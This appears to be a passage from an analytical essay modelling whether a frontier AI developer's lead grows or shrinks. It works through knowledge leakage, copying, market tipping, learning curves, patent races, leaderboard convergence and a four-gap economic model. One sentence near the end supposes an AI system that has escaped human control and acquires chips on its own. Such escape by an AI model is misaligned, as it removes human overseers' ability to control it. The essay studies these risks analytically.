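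Hanson was closer to the truth about compatibility. Today's language models share the transformer design, and one can be trained on another's text without anyone translating what is stored inside either model. But Hanson also imagined a large community of developers that shared much of their systems' knowledge, and the leading companies have moved away from such sharing.

By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how many powerful insights remained and how quickly a project could find them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it a millionfold, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. Hanson also saw no sign of such a series in AI research. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements instead, this both helps and hinders followers. More people have to know about the improvements,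 so more of them leak, but each leak is worth less than a large idea like the transformer, which fits in a single paper.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, described three things as rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. One reader objected that the first two go together, since an AI that could improve itself might produce both. The third is also easier to achieve in a fast explosion, where a leader might need to keep its secrets for only a few months.

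### The condition for a gap to grow

To put leakage into the law of motion, let x be the natural logarithm of the capability ratio, so that x is zero when the developers are level. The diffusion rate, δ, is the share of this gap that closes per unit of time because the leader's knowledge reaches the follower. With equal chips, the gap changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \theta\, c^{\lambda}\left(A_L^{\lambda-\beta} - A_F^{\lambda-\beta}\right) - \delta x$$

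The first term is the difference between the two developers' own growth rates, and the second is what leaks. When the gap is small, a leader that is 1% ahead has a growth rate about (λ − β)% higher. If g is the current growth rate, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \approx \left[(\lambda-\beta)\,g - \delta\right]x$$

so the gap grows only if

$$(\lambda-\beta)\,g > \delta$$

Two equally equipped developers can diverge only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the left side is negative and no growth rate is high enough. Even if r is above 1, the gap may shrink.

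In the earlier examples with r = 1.5, λ − β = 1/3. With an illustrative δ of 1.27 a year, 72% of a gap would close in a year if nothing reopened it. The gap then grows only if g exceeds about 3.8 a year, which means software doubling roughly every two months, whereas in those examples it starts out doubling every six months. The next table adds leakage to the case where the follower begins three months behind.

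| Month | Ratio without leakage | Ratio with leakage | Calendar lag with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 3 months |
| 6 | 1.52 | 1.36 | 2.1 months |
| 12 | 1.79 | 1.26 | 1.1 months |
| 18 | 2.61 | 1.23 | 17 days |
| 24 | 16.1 | 1.52 | 9 days |

The ratio falls until about month 17, then rises because growth has become fast enough to outweigh the leakage. By then little of the explosion is left. If software hits an abrupt limit at 1,000 times its starting level, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as the follower's when it reaches that limit, compared with 10 times as good if nothing leaks.

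The calendar lag keeps shrinking even after the ratio starts to grow. A small lag equals x divided by g, and when r is above 1, acceleration increases x and g in the same proportion. These effects cancel, leaving only the leakage, so a small lag shrinks at the rate δ whatever r is. In this example, it halves about every six and a half months.

The threshold varies a lot with both r and δ. This table gives the slowest doubling time at which a small gap still grows, assuming λ = 1.

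| δ per year | Gap closed in a year by leakage alone | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 4.6 months | 9.2 months | 13.9 months |
| 0.6 | 45% | 2.3 months | 4.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 1.27 | 72% | 1.1 months | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
| 2.5 | 92% | 17 days | 1.1 months | 1.7 months |

Davidson and Houlden expected software to double about every 11 days just after full automation. At that speed, small gaps would grow in every cell of the table, whereas at today's pace they would shrink in most cells. The initial jump in speed could therefore determine whether a lead compounds, even though it doesn't change r.

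Large gaps are harder to widen than small ones. A leader's growth advantage can't exceed its own growth rate, but the leakage term keeps rising with the gap. With r = 1.5 and δ = 1.27, a leader that is ten times as capable as its follower has to double its software about every six weeks to extend its lead, and one that is a thousand times as capable has to do so every 26 days. This assumes that a follower far behind can absorb the same share of the gap as one close behind, which is doubtful because a very weak developer might not know how to use the leader's latest methods.

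### Whether leakage speeds up too

If δ stays constant and r is above 1, growth eventually becomes fast enough for the gap to widen, provided software doesn't reach a limit first. But leakage might speed up along with research, and if δ rises in proportion to g, faster growth never helps the leader. In the example, δ starts at about 0.9 times g. If it stayed at that multiple, the gap would close however fast software improved, because λ − β is only a third.

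Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay that if progress became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because people would still work in companies and governments and use roughly the same internet. Kokotajlo wasn't confident whether AI would make spying easier or harder. The essay's historical example is the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still didn't build its first bomb until four years after the United States.

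In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, one reader argued that hoarding should become easier if research speeds up and spying doesn't. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but didn't know whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of the calendar lag.

The argument is convincing for staff moves, because people won't change jobs 100 times as often. It is much less convincing for distillation. MiniMax took a day to switch to Anthropic's new model, so a leader that released better models more often would also supply better training material more often. The argument is even less convincing when followers use the leader's newest model for research, because a better model speeds up their work as soon as it goes on sale. Most channels that keep pace with research depend on the leader selling access. If it stopped, followers would be left mainly with the slower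 channels, though theft would still be possible.

### Gan's model of a follower that copies

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar equation to study how long a country could pause its AI development before a rival caught up. The follower does its own research at speed a and also closes a share δ of the capability gap, G, each month. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν, the gap changes at the rate

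$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \nu - a - \delta G$$

The gap moves towards a resting level of

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. Halving δ doubles the resting gap. A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research never loses its place, and a slower one eventually does unless it finishes first.

The same reasoning applies to developers with different stocks of chips. In the earlier example, where r was exactly 1 and the leader had twice the follower's chips, the capability ratio doubled every six months. With a δ of 1.27 a year, it settles near 3 instead. If r is below 1, both developers' growth slows while the leakage continues, so the ratio eventually falls back towards 1 even if the leader has more chips.

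Copying also changes what happens when a leader stops. Without leakage, a follower with equal, fixed chips takes exactly its calendar lag to catch up. In Gan's model it takes

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

where G₀ is the gap when the leader stops. This is longer than the lag, because the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying. By the time it has closed half the gap, copying helps it only half as much as before. Its own research would need about 29 months to cover the whole distance, and the two together need 12.

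Gan sets the lag at six months and the catch-up time at 12 months, then works backwards to the leakage that would produce them. In the full model, where progress accelerates and the stock of chips grows, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Over 12 months, that rate gives the δ of 1.27 in the examples above. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Both targets come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as judgments. The choice of targets greatly affects the result. In the simple version of the model, with catch-up time still at 12 months, copying would supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight.

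Gan's capability index also differs from ln A. It runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The choice of scale doesn't affect the share of a tiny gap that closes each month, but a six-month gap isn't tiny on such a scale. A δ of 1.27 is therefore only a plausible value to try in the law of motion.

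In this calibration, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability and date. The leader normally spends half its computing power on capability research, but it could cut that share to about 0.9% and stay ahead. If the leader cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it in about 20 months.

Of two followers equally far behind, the one that does more of its own research is more dangerous. Gan considers a follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing. If the leader stopped, this follower would catch up in 4.4 months, less time than its lag, because it keeps adding chips. Growing computing power also helps the original follower. A pause by both sides would leave the capability gap unchanged, but if the follower secretly resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months to catch up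 instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it would need 5.7 months.

Halving the diffusion rate extends the catch-up time from the original 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5. Better security therefore helps a halted leader, but even a large improvement delays the follower by only about three months in this example.

### Cheaper training and small advantages

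Leakage closes gaps in software, but a developer with more chips can still train better models. Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that every improvement reaches everyone at once, so developers differ only in how much they spend on computing power. Better hardware and algorithms then have two effects. The "access effect" lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" lets each developer get better performance from its existing budget.

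Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Improvements that cut costs like this let a small company match what the leader could do a few years earlier. The leader uses the same improvements to go further, so it continues to reach new capabilities first even as the old ones spread. In practice, the largest developers have also widened the gap by raising their spending faster than everyone else and keeping some discoveries to themselves.

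A performance ceiling removes this advantage, as the shared limit on software did in the earlier example. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now hardly helps. Pilz and colleagues note that a slowdown in returns can have a similar effect well before performance reaches a hard ceiling.

In zero-sum contests, however, a small advantage can matter a lot. A trading program that is slightly faster than its rivals can take a profit before they react, and a slightly better legal argument can win the whole case. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even when their models are only marginally better. At month 18 of the example with leakage, the follower was 17 days behind and the leader's software was 1.23 times as good. That gap would hardly matter to a follower designing a new drug, but a follower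 racing the leader to find and exploit the same software flaw might lose most of the time.

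## Asking whether markets favour the leader

A leader whose software is only slightly better than its rivals' might still win most customers. Those customers pay for research and generate data that can improve the next model, so a market could help preserve a lead even if r is below 1. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when this happens. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about how customers choose, how companies set prices and how predictable research is.

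### How a market tips

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models competition between two new technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each buys whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good.

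Suppose customers value their favourite technology at $5 more than the alternative, and every existing user of a technology adds $2 to its value. Someone who prefers B will then buy A if A has at least three more users than B. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Customer | Prefers | Buys | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 |
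| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | B | B | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | A | A | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | B | A | 6 | 2 |

The eighth customer prefers B but buys A because A's three extra users are worth $6. Everyone who arrives later will buy A too, and its advantage will grow with every sale. If the three customers who prefer B had arrived first, all eight would have bought B.

With these numbers, the market tips after nine customers on average. A technology level with its rival wins half the time. With a lead of one customer it wins two thirds of the time, and with a lead of two it wins five sixths. Once A is 100 users ahead, B would have to improve by more than $195 to win back even the people who prefer it.

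An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars in this way. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the time. Large manufacturers switched to petrol, which made it more common still. Arthur thought steam might well have been preferable if engineers had developed it properly.

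Tipping depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. Arthur notes that two technologies can share the market if these benefits level off. If each technology in the example stopped gaining value after its second user, adoption could never add more than $4, and everyone would keep buying their favourite.

The model also leaves out prices. A company selling B could win the eighth customer with a discount of just over $1, and it would have good reason to offer it, since losing that sale means losing all the later ones. Customers in the model also never choose again, so the leader keeps every user it wins, whereas someone who pays for an AI model by the month can leave whenever a better one comes out.

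### Learning by selling

A company can also benefit from its own past sales if experience makes production cheaper. Suppose unit cost falls by 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubles. A leader that has made 8,000 units is three doublings ahead of a follower that has made 1,000, so its unit cost is about half as high. The leader can charge slightly less than the follower's cost and still make a profit, taking every sale and preventing the follower from gaining the experience it needs to lower its own cost.

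If the follower sold as much as the leader from then on, the advantage would fade. After another 100,000 units each, the leader's costs would be only 2% lower than the follower's. A learning curve therefore protects a leader only if the leader also wins most of the new sales.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988), in *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies*, identify conditions under which such competition ends in monopoly and others under which it persists. In the central example of an earlier version, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1985), a rival can enter the market at any time by paying a small sunk cost. The threat of entry still has no effect on the established company, because a newcomer would start with higher costs and might never earn back what it paid to enter if its arrival set off a price war.

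Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, model two companies with somewhat different products competing for a series of buyers. If the companies care either very little or very much about future profits, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances rise as its lead grows. But Cabral and Riordan also construct examples in which neither is true. A follower could do better, for example, if the leader had already learned all it could. The leader would then gain only the price of the next sale, while the follower would also gain experience and so have more reason to offer a discount.

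They also find that when a longer lead makes the next sale more likely, the ability to learn leaves the companies worse off, although society benefits. Both companies know how valuable a lead is, so they sell cheaply to get one and pass much of the gain to their customers, which means a market can favour the leader without making it very profitable.

AI developers learn from serving customers, for instance how to handle each request with fewer chips. The more of this knowledge leaks out of the company, the less it protects the leader, because it lowers the follower's costs too.

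### Who gains more from the next invention

A company that already dominates a market has profits to protect. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked whether this gives it a stronger reason to invest than a newcomer has. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) reviews their model, in which a monopolist and a potential rival compete for the patent on a new technology, and whoever spends more gets it. If a monopoly earns 100 and two competitors would earn 30 each, the monopolist would pay up to 70 to keep the rival out, while the rival would pay at most 30 to get in.

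| | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins the patent | 100 | 0 |
| Rival wins the patent | 30 | 30 |
| Value of winning | 70 | 30 |

The incumbent can outbid the rival because competition would reduce total profit by 40, and only the incumbent can prevent that loss. The same holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined. If the products were different enough to attract different customers, two companies might earn 55 each. Winning would then be worth 55 to the rival and only 45 to the incumbent.

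Gilbert points out that the result assumes the higher spender is almost certain to win, the patent blocks all competition except from the old technology, and there is no other way into the market. If there were three ways in, each worth 30 to a rival, the incumbent would have to spend just over 90 to block them all, which is more than the 70 it would be protecting. AI has many ways in, and few new training methods have a patent that could stop others from using something similar.

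The model also assumes that the two companies can't make a deal. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if the winner can sell the patent, a newcomer that is better at research will always win the race. It could then sell the patent to the incumbent for a price between 30 and 70, which would leave both better off than if they competed. The market still ends up with a monopoly, but the monopolist needn't be the incumbent, because the newcomer could equally well buy the incumbent's patent.

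Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983, using a model in which spending more on research makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its current technology, and a discovery would make that technology worthless and earn its owner 150. A rival that starts with nothing would gain 150 from the discovery, while an incumbent facing no threat would gain only 50. If the rival has an even chance of success, the incumbent can expect to earn 50 without a discovery of its own, so making one is worth 100 to it. That is still less than the rival would gain, so the incumbent invests less.

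The two models lead to the same conclusion when an incumbent is certain to lose its market if it does nothing. This is always the case in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, because the rival gets the patent unless the incumbent outbids it. In real research, the rival might fail, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profits until the rival succeeds.

Reinganum extended the result in 1985 to a series of discoveries, each of which makes the previous one obsolete. In this model, the leader invests less than each challenger, so the lead tends to change hands. However, Gilbert finds numerical examples in which the old technology remains a close substitute and the incumbent invests more than twice as much as a newcomer.

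AI fits neither economic model neatly. New AI models replace old ones quickly, as in Reinganum's series. But the leader is one of several competitors, so it has less monopoly profit to lose by replacing its own product and faces a serious threat that a competitor will replace it. I expect both to weaken its incentive to delay innovation.

### Whether the company behind gives up

In Reinganum's model, companies gain nothing from past research until they make a discovery, so neither can be partway to the next one. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead assumes that experience raises the chance of success. It also assumes that one company could profit from the race but two would lose money if both kept going. If the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, a head start of any size makes it quit. The follower knows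 that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile, so any money it spent until then would be wasted.

The follower has a reason to continue if it can jump ahead. This might happen when research has several stages, because a less experienced company can get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It might also happen if companies learn about each other's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up before the leader reacts. AI research seems to have both features. A follower that finds a better training method can overtake a company with more experience of the old one, and rivals often don't know what a developer has built until it releases a model.

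Followers may even work harder than leaders. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a company's chance of success depends on its current spending and its accumulated experience. The leader can spend less because of its experience, while the follower spends more to close the gap. This always happens if each extra piece of experience helps less than the last. If experience has increasing returns, a company has more reason to keep building it, but a follower still tries to catch up once it has enough experience.

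*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) offers a more general rule: the gap between two companies tends to move in whichever direction increases their combined payoff, which is their profits minus the cost of their efforts. Suppose two evenly matched companies earn 30 each, but if one pulls far ahead it earns 90 and the other earns 5. The leader would gain 60 by pulling away and the follower would lose only 25, so the leader tries harder and the gap tends to widen. If they instead earned 45 each when level, and the leader earned 70 and the follower 5 when far apart, the leader would gain 25 and the follower would lose 40. The follower would then try harder, and the gap would tend to narrow.

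The cost of racing can change this, because the companies may move gradually towards a position where both can make less effort, such as one in which the contest is effectively over. Budd and colleagues also found cases in which the follower works harder even though every other effect favours the leader. Each company's expectations about the other's behaviour can sustain a pattern that one would not predict from profits alone.

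How aggressively companies compete on price also affects which of them will pay most for a new production method. Jan Boone, whose work is also in Gilbert's survey, concludes that it will be the most efficient company if competition is fierce and the least efficient if competition is weak. When customers all go to the cheapest supplier, a small cost advantage is worth a great deal to the company that has it, but cutting costs is worth almost nothing to a company that would still be more expensive.

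A leader can also extend its lead without spending more than its rival. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two companies that have equal research budgets and choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap never closes. The follower therefore has a reason to choose the other line, even if it is less promising, and on average it falls further behind. This result holds only if the second line is nearly as good as the first. If one is clearly better, both companies choose it, which may be why nearly every large AI developer uses transformers.

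### Fixed costs and price wars

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, apply this kind of economics to the market for large AI models. They find fierce competition among the leading developers but also large economies of scale and scope, which could concentrate the market later. The published version, Korinek and Vipra (2025), traces these economies to the high fixed cost of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It warns of a possible natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several.

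Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $50 a year to run for each customer. The leader has 20 million customers, the follower has 5 million, and both charge $150 a year. In the first year, the leader makes a profit of $1 billion while the follower loses $500 million. If the next model costs $2.5 billion to develop, a company would need all 25 million customers to break even in a year at that price.

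Fixed costs of this kind have been rising quickly. *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (Markus' Academy, 2025), which summarises a talk by Anton Korinek, reports that the effective computing power developers use for training has been growing tenfold a year. Part of that growth comes from cheaper chips and better algorithms, so costs rise more slowly, but a follower must still spend far more each year to keep up.

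Price competition has the opposite effect. Once both companies have trained their models, the development money is already spent, and either would rather sell at $60 than lose the customer. If the models are interchangeable, the price falls towards $50 and neither company recovers any of its $1 billion. In the extreme case Gilbert describes, a second company that expects such a price war never invests, and the first has a monopoly without needing a patent.

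AI hasn't followed that pattern so far. The wiki entry *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* notes that the paper's evidence includes near-cutthroat pricing and a newcomer that reached the top in 17 months. Investors have evidently been willing to pay for an expensive second, third and fourth model. They may expect the products to differ enough to support a profit, or hope to back the company that survives.

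Low prices reduce the revenue available for research, which hurts a leader that lives on its sales more than a follower with a rich parent company or a government behind it. Low prices can also hurt the follower more. Cabral and Riordan show that when companies have running costs they could avoid by closing, a learning curve can give one of them a reason to price its rival out of the market. Whether an AI price war helps the leader therefore depends mainly on which company can afford to lose money for longer.

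### Data and switching costs

An AI model might become more valuable as more people adopt it, most obviously because they generate user data. The developer can learn from this data which answers work and which tasks the model gets wrong, and use it to train a better model. But the market tips towards the developer with more users only if the extra data keeps improving the model noticeably. A company with 10 million users has probably seen most common requests already, so a rival with 100 million would learn mainly about rare ones. Records of long, difficult jobs might be more useful, because they are scarcer and often show whether the work succeeded. A follower can also get some of the benefit through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's.

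Switching appears to be easy for many programmers. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from the code editor Cursor in which the most-used model changed nearly every month. It also describes a group of Chinese models from early 2026 as within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. But Graylin argues against the idea of a winner-take-all race, and people who use a tool offering many models are unusually likely to switch. A company that has built its procedures around one model, or a person whose chatbot remembers years of conversations, has more to lose by switching.

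Developers can also make switching harder. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of Korinek and Vipra, reports their concern that AI companies will have growing reasons to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. If a model comes built into the software an office already uses, switching to a slightly better rival may not be worth the trouble. The leader in distribution would then keep its customers, even if another company led in AI.

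### Convergence on the leaderboards

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether competition has narrowed the gaps. The paper models developers as dividing their investment among capabilities such as coding and mathematics. Each developer tries to maximise how often its language model beats the others, minus the cost of the investment.

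They prove that the gaps shrink to zero if two conditions hold. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that further investment eventually adds almost nothing as a developer's total investment grows. The second is catch-up, meaning that where developers are behind, they improve enough to offset a fixed share of the gaps.

An example shows why both are necessary. Suppose that in each round a follower gains points equal to a fifth of its gap to the leader. If the leader gains 10 points a round, the gap settles at 50, as it would in Gan's model of copying. If diminishing returns reduce the leader's gains to 1 point a round, the gap falls to 5. It disappears only as the leader's progress stops. If the leader's gains instead rose to 20 points a round, the gap would widen to 100.

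Raman and colleagues also work out when developers would choose to catch up. If κ is the share of its gap that a follower is sure to gain in each round, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p\mu}{M + p\mu}$$

where p is the least that an extra point of capability can add to a developer's win rate, μ measures how much room for improvement a follower has relative to its gap, and M is the fastest rate at which extra investment becomes more expensive. With pμ = 0.1 and M = 0.4, κ is 0.2. If costs rise four times as steeply, it falls to about 0.06.

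This result depends on strong conditions. Every kind of investment has to improve every capability in which a developer is behind, so spending on creative writing must also improve mathematics. The condition fails in the paper's example of two specialised developers, where each kind of spending improves only one skill. It also fails if a follower is far behind and has little room to improve, perhaps because it can't get enough chips. Raman and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, so a follower might still catch up without them.

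The assumption of diminishing returns is the more serious problem for self-improving AI. Developers in the model never spend more than a fixed amount per round, because the most they can win is limited and the cost of investment doesn't change. After full automation, better software would make research cheaper, and with r above 1 the leader's gains could rise from one round to the next. Developers in the model also consider only the current round, so no leader invests to deter a rival and no company runs out of money.

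The evidence comes mainly from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. Raman and colleagues used ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. In one test, they looked at 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The pattern was stronger in 2026 than in 2025, and random noise in the ratings would explain only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

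That number measures whether developers improve more when they are further behind than usual, because the calculation gives each developer its own baseline in each category. A developer that was always about 100 points behind could produce the same result. The method also tends to exaggerate catch-up when it has few observations per developer, because a score well below a developer's own average will usually be followed by one closer to it. Here it has about nine observations per developer.

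The direct comparison is more convincing. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61% and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers releasing several similar models can't explain all of this narrowing, since the number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. With a 100-point advantage on this scale, the higher-rated model wins about 64% of comparisons.

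Even so, the ratings measure which answers people like. If two models answer an ordinary question well, voters can't tell which would be better at AI research, so the ratings could converge while the developers' software levels did not. Raman and colleagues are also careful not to claim that the leaderboards caused the convergence.

Customers have spread out as well. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure counts four developers with equal shares as four, but as fewer if one dominates. Models near the top, within 150 points of the leader, received 70% of the traffic. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and some of its traffic goes to models that software has chosen automatically.

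The developers still have different strengths. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the developer was consistently better or worse at the skill than its overall strength would predict. Cohere, for instance, was always relatively good at creative writing. Such differences make it easier for several companies to earn a profit, and so harder for the leader to gain by keeping the others out.

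### The features AI has and lacks

AI clearly has high and rising fixed costs, which favour a leader. The other features that favour a leader are weak, missing or limited to part of the market.

| Feature | In AI so far |
|---|---|
| High fixed costs | Strong, since each new model needs a very large investment |
| More users make the product better | Probably modest, mainly through data |
| Customers find it hard to leave | Weak for many programmers, stronger where AI comes built into other products |
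| The leader can block other ways in | Weak, because patents rarely stop similar methods |
| One product suits everyone | Mostly missing, since developers have different strengths |

This combination looks more like an expensive industry with a few large competitors than a social network. Fixed costs can reduce the number of developers, but they don't determine which ones survive, and a follower with enough money can keep competing. On present evidence, customers alone are unlikely to turn a small technical lead into a permanent one.

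Full automation could add a learning curve that doesn't depend on sales, which the market now lacks. A leader that kept its best models for its own research would then need the market mainly to raise money for chips. An AI system that had escaped human control might need the market only until it could get chips some other way.

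## Combining research, deployment and investment in one model

A leader's income pays for chips, the chips let it run more AI, and running AI at scale can teach it how to build a better model. Each of these effects might be too weak to preserve a lead by itself, even though together they are strong enough. Sytsma therefore combines them in a single model of two rival economies and looks for what the RAND report calls a decisive economic advantage, where the income gap keeps widening on its own and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers only to wealth, unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

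### Four gaps

The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower.

- The technology gap, q, compares how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
- The deployment gap, u, compares how much AI labour each economy uses.
- The hardware gap, h, compares the chips, data centres and power available to run AI.
- The income gap, y, compares income per person.

Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. (Sytsma's own symbols include λ and β, with different meanings from the ones used so far, so these are replacements.)

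AI in this model can do any job a person can, and income also depends on ordinary capital such as factories. If k is the gap in ordinary capital, then

$$y = 0.3k + 0.7(q + u)$$

Suppose the leader is 28% ahead in both technology and deployment, which makes q and u 0.25 each. Its income is at first 42% higher than the follower's. The extra income and higher returns then attract investment. Once capital has fully adjusted, k equals y, the formula reduces to y = q + u, and the leader's income is 65% higher. Sytsma runs the model with capital adjusting either immediately or over years. Slower adjustment delays the income gap but doesn't change whether it eventually grows.

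The leader begins with a head start of three months to two years. During this period, outside advantages such as better laboratories or looser regulation widen the gaps. These advantages then fade, and the outcome depends on how the gaps affect one another.

### Two routes to divergence with plentiful hardware

If hardware doesn't limit deployment, technology and deployment follow two equations:

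$$\frac{dq}{dt} = aq + bu \qquad\qquad \frac{du}{dt} = pq - su$$

The coefficient a describes how the technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if the follower learns from the leader faster than the leader pulls away, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. It is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than enough to offset what the follower learns. The coefficient b is the rate at which the deployment gap adds to the technology gap, because the leader learns from deployment. The coefficient p is the rate at which the technology gap adds to the deployment gap, because better technology encourages more deployment. The deployment gap shrinks at the rate s as the leader runs out of new uses for AI and the follower copies the existing ones.

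To find the threshold, suppose deployment has settled at the level that the current technology gap supports. Then pq = su, so u = pq/s. Putting this into the first equation gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \left(a + \frac{bp}{s}\right)q$$

and the gap grows if the bracket is positive. A full stability analysis gives the same threshold.

If a is positive, the bracket is positive too, because b, p and s can't be negative. This condition is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. It is stricter than requiring r to be above 1, because a is the research feedback that remains after leakage.

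If a is negative, the gap can still grow, provided that

$$bp > |a|\,s$$

The left side is the strength of the loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment. The right side combines the two forces that shrink the gaps, diffusion and saturation. If each closes gaps at a rate of 0.25 a year, b and p need only be slightly above 0.25. A leader could then pull away permanently even though its knowledge leaks steadily and its AI does nothing to speed up AI research. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

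### Income, chips and learning

An economy can't learn from AI that it lacks the chips to run. When the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, the model pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows, and only AI that is actually running contributes to learning or income. The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = aq + bh \qquad\qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = my - fh$$

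Here m is how strongly a lead in income becomes a lead in hardware, and f is how quickly a hardware lead fades as the follower builds its own. With capital fully adjusted, y = q + h. The same method as before shows that a gap with negative a grows if

$$bm > |a|\,(f - m)$$

A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower. It slows the leader, but it also makes progress depend on who can afford more chips, and the leader has the higher income. This feedback between income and progress can work even if research knowledge spreads fairly freely, because a follower that knows the methods still has to pay for the hardware.

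The test for a shortage is rather crude because it compares the two economies' gaps and does not measure whether either one has run out of chips. Two countries with equal and enormous hardware surpluses would count as short of hardware as soon as one deployed more AI than the other.

### A lead that fades and one that explodes

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of coefficients, called archetypes. The "scaling wall" has fast diffusion and very little learning, while the "development flywheel" has almost equally fast diffusion but very strong learning. A third, the "stable gap", lies between them.

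| Coefficient | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology self-feedback, a | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Learning from deployment, b | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Technology's effect on deployment, p | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Saturation, s, and hardware fade, f | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reinvestment in hardware, m | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

A six-month head start at the archetypes' rate of 0.5 a year produces gaps of about 0.25 each in technology, deployment and hardware. Hardware becomes the limit almost immediately in all three cases, so the condition involving income and chips is the one that matters.

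In the scaling wall, bm is 0.0005 and |a|(f − m) is 0.06. Learning is more than a hundred times too weak to sustain the lead, so the lead fades. In the flywheel, bm is 0.09 and |a|(f − m) is 0.02, so the lead grows. The next table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, calculated from the equations with fully adjusted capital and no further outside advantage.

| Years after the head start | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
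|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.61 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 22 |
| 15 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 790 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 1.8 million |

The flywheel produces a hundredfold gap in under 13 years, even without self-reinforcing technology. If hardware were plentiful, the gap would grow much faster, with its logarithm doubling every year instead of every four and a half years.

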